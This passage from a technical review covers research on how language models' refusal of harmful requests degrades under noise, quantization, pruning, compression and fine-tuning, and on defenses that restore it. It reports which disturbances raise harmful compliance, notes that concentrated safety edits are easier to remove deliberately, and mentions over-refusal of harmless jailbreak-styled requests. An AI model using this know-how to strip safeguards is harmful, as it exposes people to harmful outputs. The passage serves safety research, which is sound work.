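Rounding and pruning also add errors to the weights. If those errors behave like random noise, the same calculation applies:

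| Disturbance | Typical error per weight | Shift relative to a signal of 0.0128 | Shift relative to a signal of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise as large as the update | 0.0001 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.0001 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0018 | 14% | 36% |
| Setting the smaller half of the weights to zero | 0.0053 | 42% | 107% |

(These figures assume bell-shaped weights and a rounding scheme in which each group of 64 weights has its own evenly spaced levels, 16 of them for 4 bits and 256 for 8 bits.)

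Strong directions should thus withstand rounding and pruning better than weak ones. Spreading an edit over many weak directions of the same matrix doesn't average out the error, because the edit's response to any unit-length input can't exceed the strength of the strongest of those directions.

It may seem that 4-bit rounding should erase the update altogether, since neighboring levels are about 0.006 apart and the update changes a typical weight by 0.0001. But the original weights lie anywhere between two levels, and a small push moves the few that are close to a boundary across it. A direction of strength 0.05 spread over the whole matrix changes the rounded value of only about 0.2% of the weights. Each of those moves by a full step, so on average the direction keeps its strength. (The bf16 updates discussed earlier were different, because their weights started exactly on a level.)

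Low-rank compression of ΔW keeps its outliers. In practice, though, developers compress the finished matrix W, whose random part can reach 2.56 in this example, so even an update direction of strength 0.05 is far too weak to be kept on its own. It survives to the extent that it lies along directions where W is already strong, which is question (b). Compressing the model could therefore remove a behavior that is an obvious outlier in its update.

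The analysis so far covers the signal inside one matrix. Every other matrix adds its own error, and the prompts a model only narrowly refuses are again the most vulnerable to these errors.

### Refusal after noise and rounding

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed Llama 3 8B Instruct in several ways and measured how often it then answered harmful requests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

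| Disturbance | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% |

Even the strongest noise, which more than doubled the perplexity, left most refusals in place. Rounding the weights to 4 bits harmed text prediction less than the weakest noise did but harmed refusal more, and two other measures of harmful compliance showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues added equally large noise to every parameter, whereas rounding errors are larger where the weights are larger.

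In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) quantized three small chat models, which means storing their weights at lower precision, in this case 4 bits. For the two models whose behavior changed, Kaya also made copies with artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Three copies shuffled the real rounding errors within each group of weights, three used Gaussian noise, and one reversed the sign of every rounding error. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B was tested with a stress test that makes refusing harder, and Llama 3.2 3B with ordinary jailbreak prompts.

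| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of the 4-bit error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Rounding made one model less safe and the other, Llama, more likely to refuse requests. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it did not get better at recognizing harm. When Kaya scaled the actual rounding error up or down, behavior changed almost in proportion.

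This pattern would be expected if refusal depends on how far an error points along a few sensitive directions. The effects of random errors would then cancel on average, because the errors point either way, and reversing an error would reverse its effect. The real rounding error may not differ from random errors in any other respect. The six random errors moved Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so the real error's shift of −10.3 is larger than any of theirs, but not far outside their range. Kaya did not separate outliers from bulk in either the rounding error or the models' safety training, so the experiment can't show whether the sensitive directions are strong ones.

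*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a broader audit, found much larger losses. It compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their originals. In ten of the versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while measured text quality stayed about the same or improved. Kadadekar also computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In every 4-bit version examined, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's.

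So the model can lose the behavior even if the direction remains, for example because harmful prompts activate the direction less strongly or because the model was already close to complying.

The two studies also disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Two common 4-bit methods cut its refusal rate by 21 and 23 points in Kadadekar's audit, but neither made it significantly more compliant in Kaya's tests. The studies used different prompts and software, and each piece of software produces its own rounding errors, so it is risky to generalize about where refusal is located in the weights from any single quantized model. Quantization can also restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. *Q-realign* (2026) does this by adjusting the quantization settings, which takes under 40 minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model.

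Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that the margin of refusal matters more than its location. After a short round of additional safety training, Llama 3 answered 6.7% of harmful requests at full precision and 9.0% with 4-bit weights, so rounding now added about 2 points instead of 10. Perplexity rose from 8.3 to 9.4. A further stage of training, designed to make refusals withstand disturbances, did not change the 4-bit figure but improved other measures somewhat.

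They also compared the layers that standard pruning scores mark as important for safety with the layers where noise or rounding did the most damage. The two sets did not consistently match, so a layer can evidently matter a great deal for refusal without being fragile.

### Refusal after pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning half of a model's weights produces the largest error in the first table and can seriously damage the model. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned Llama 2 7B Chat this way. The share of plainly worded harmful requests the model answered rose from 16% to 17% with one pruning method and to 60% with another. General damage may explain part of the larger increase, because the second method damaged Llama 3 8B so badly that they left that model out.

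Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in all the compressed models they examined. The best place to find that direction had moved to a different layer or prompt token in most of the pruned models, but had not moved in the quantized ones. They link the move to the loss of safety, but they have only a handful of pruned models, and some of those lost very little safety.

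Sparing certain circuits during pruning seems to help preserve refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, with 30% of the model pruned and the same amount of compute, refusal rates were up to 50% higher when the method spared circuits it had identified as important for alignment. These circuits are groups of connected components, not singular directions.

The prediction about low-rank compression remains largely untested. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) truncated the weight matrices of Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models' moral judgments got worse when they had no examples to follow, and partially recovered when they had some. Fairness also declined, while resistance to misleading changes in the wording of a question generally improved. But the study did not test whether the models refuse dangerous requests, and the Llama model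 was the pretrained version, which had no safety training to lose. Ye and colleagues found losses on SafetyBench, but they truncated the update and enlarged what was left, so their results don't test the prediction.

One could test the prediction by compressing a safety-trained model to several ranks, measuring refusal and general ability at each rank, and comparing the declines with the share of the safety update that lies along W's strong directions.

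A concentrated edit should resist accidental damage from noise and rounding fairly well, but someone who wants to remove it deliberately has only a small part of the model to change. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) attributes the fragility of safety training to this kind of concentration and proposes a training method that makes refusal depend on a broader set of neurons. By the calculation above, an edit spread over weaker directions of one matrix could be more exposed to rounding. Spreading it over more matrices at the same strength would avoid that problem.

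### Why later training can undo an intact edit

Fine-tuning is harder to predict than noise, because the directions that new examples share may include some that matter for refusal.

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing how location affects this. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on about 65,600 human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then truncated the update to its strongest directions. Keeping six directions per matrix, without rescaling, brought harmful compliance within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. The experiments in the earlier section lacked this direct truncation test of refusal, and the result is good evidence that an update's strongest directions can produce refusal. The test doesn't isolate the bulk, because the deleted part probably contained many weaker outliers. It also used explicit harmful requests, which are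 the easiest to refuse.

Next, they strengthened those top directions and fine-tuned the models on other data. Before this fine-tuning, every model refused all the test requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered afterward, first for the ordinary model and then the strengthened one.

| Model and number of safety examples | Math problems | General instructions | Adversarial examples |
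|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Llama 2 7B, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Mistral 7B, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |
| Mistral 7B, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |

Strengthening helped in eleven of the twelve cases, and it lowered accuracy on the math task by at most about one point. But it barely protected Mistral against training on general instructions, which contain nothing malicious. Too much strengthening also made the models write nonsense, and this happened sooner when Perin and colleagues strengthened the whole update instead of only its top directions.

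One explanation for the loss of refusals is that fine-tuning counteracts the top safety directions. The evidence is that these directions account for a smaller share of the combined update after fine-tuning, and that refusals held up better where the share fell less. However, the share falls whenever new training adds something outside those directions. Suppose the safety update has size 1, and the part along its top directions has size 0.6. If later training adds an unrelated update of size 1 outside those directions, the share falls from 0.60 to 0.42, even though the safety directions are as strong as before.

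Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that safety in Llama 2 chat models depended on a small share of ranks, but that freezing the critical parts did not stop fine-tuning from undoing the safety training. This is evidence that new training can bypass an edit without damaging it.

In the first section's example, harmful prompts had a component of 20 along a direction of strength 0.1, which added 2 to the output. If later training changes an earlier layer so that the component falls to 15, the direction adds only 1.5, even though its own matrix hasn't changed. A later layer could also learn to respond less to the output. Both changes can happen whether the original edit is an outlier or in the bulk, so being an outlier can protect a behavior from noise but doesn't guarantee that it will last through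 further training.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, observed something very similar when they compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a version fine-tuned on medical data. At the layer they examined, harmful prompts produced about a quarter less output along the refusal direction in the medical model. Almost all of this loss came from changes earlier in the network, which altered the layer's inputs, rather than from changes to the layer's own output weights. This is one layer of one model, but it shows that inspecting the weights where refusal is visible can miss the cause of its decline.

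### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, base a defense on the same observation. If a layer with weights W receives activations h, small changes to both alter its output, before any nonlinearity, by approximately

ΔW·h + W·Δh

The first term comes from changes to the layer's weights and the second from changes to its input activations. Peng and colleagues conclude that limiting only one of them is not enough. For a given prompt, though, the activations can change only if weights in earlier layers change. A tight enough limit on every weight would therefore keep the activations from changing, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything new. Their conclusion still applies to practical defenses, which leave some weights free to change.

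Their method imposes two constraints during fine-tuning. The first keeps weight changes out of the input directions that harmful prompts use most, so the layer responds to those prompts as before. The second penalizes changes in certain features of the activations on harmful prompts. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into many rarely active features.

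The next table shows results averaged over three ordinary tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying news and solving math problems. Each cell gives the figures for ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier defense with the lowest rate of harmful answers, and the coupled constraints.

| Model | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52%, 19%, 11% | 85%, 78%, 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66%, 18%, 10% | 87%, 74%, 88% |
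| Mistral 7B | 64%, 34%, 24% | 86%, 74%, 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42%, 20%, 10% | 91%, 84%, 92% |

Each constraint alone beats most of the earlier defenses, and the combination does best. Ponkshe and colleagues could not isolate harmful training with projection, but they used output directions. Peng and colleagues protect input directions, where math problems and harmful requests may differ much more. A control that protected an equally large random set of input directions would show how much the choice of directions matters.

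The protection is incomplete. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama 2 still gave harmful answers 31% of the time, compared with 82% after ordinary fine-tuning. Faster training also weakened the protection considerably. The method requires full access to the model and a good sparse autoencoder, which Peng and colleagues trained on about 100 million tokens. They tested the method on models with seven to nine billion parameters. The tests used mainly explicit harmful requests, so its resistance to sophisticated jailbreaks is unknown.

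### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

The method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, spectral refusal alignment (SPECTRA), repairs a model after the damage has happened. It takes the refusal direction from the original safe model and adds a small low-rank change to the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training. The change strengthens the output along the refusal direction, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful prompts. They tested it on publicly available models fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance:

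| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests in its field answered | Success of an automated jailbreak | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 29% → 12% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17% → 7% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8% → 7% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20% → 5% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 72% → 7% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

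The repair worked very well on Gemma and less consistently on Llama. Its low rate of false refusals is an advantage, since the five other methods in the comparison raised that rate by 7.5 to 94 points on average.

In the medical Llama model, the repair compensated at one layer for a signal that earlier layers no longer delivered. A concentrated change can thus restore a behavior that was lost elsewhere. It would work equally well whether the original safety training was concentrated or spread out, so the result is not evidence that safety training sits in a few directions of the repaired layer.

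The repair made some models worse at other tasks. The finance version of Gemma, which gained the most safety, lost 5 points on BoolQ and 3.5 on RTE, a test of drawing inferences from text. In longer conversations, the two finance models became worse at remembering earlier instructions, while both medical models improved. All the scores on that test were low to begin with, so these changes may be mostly chance. Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the strength and rank of the change separately for each model, and they expect that attacks designed to evade the repair could get around it.
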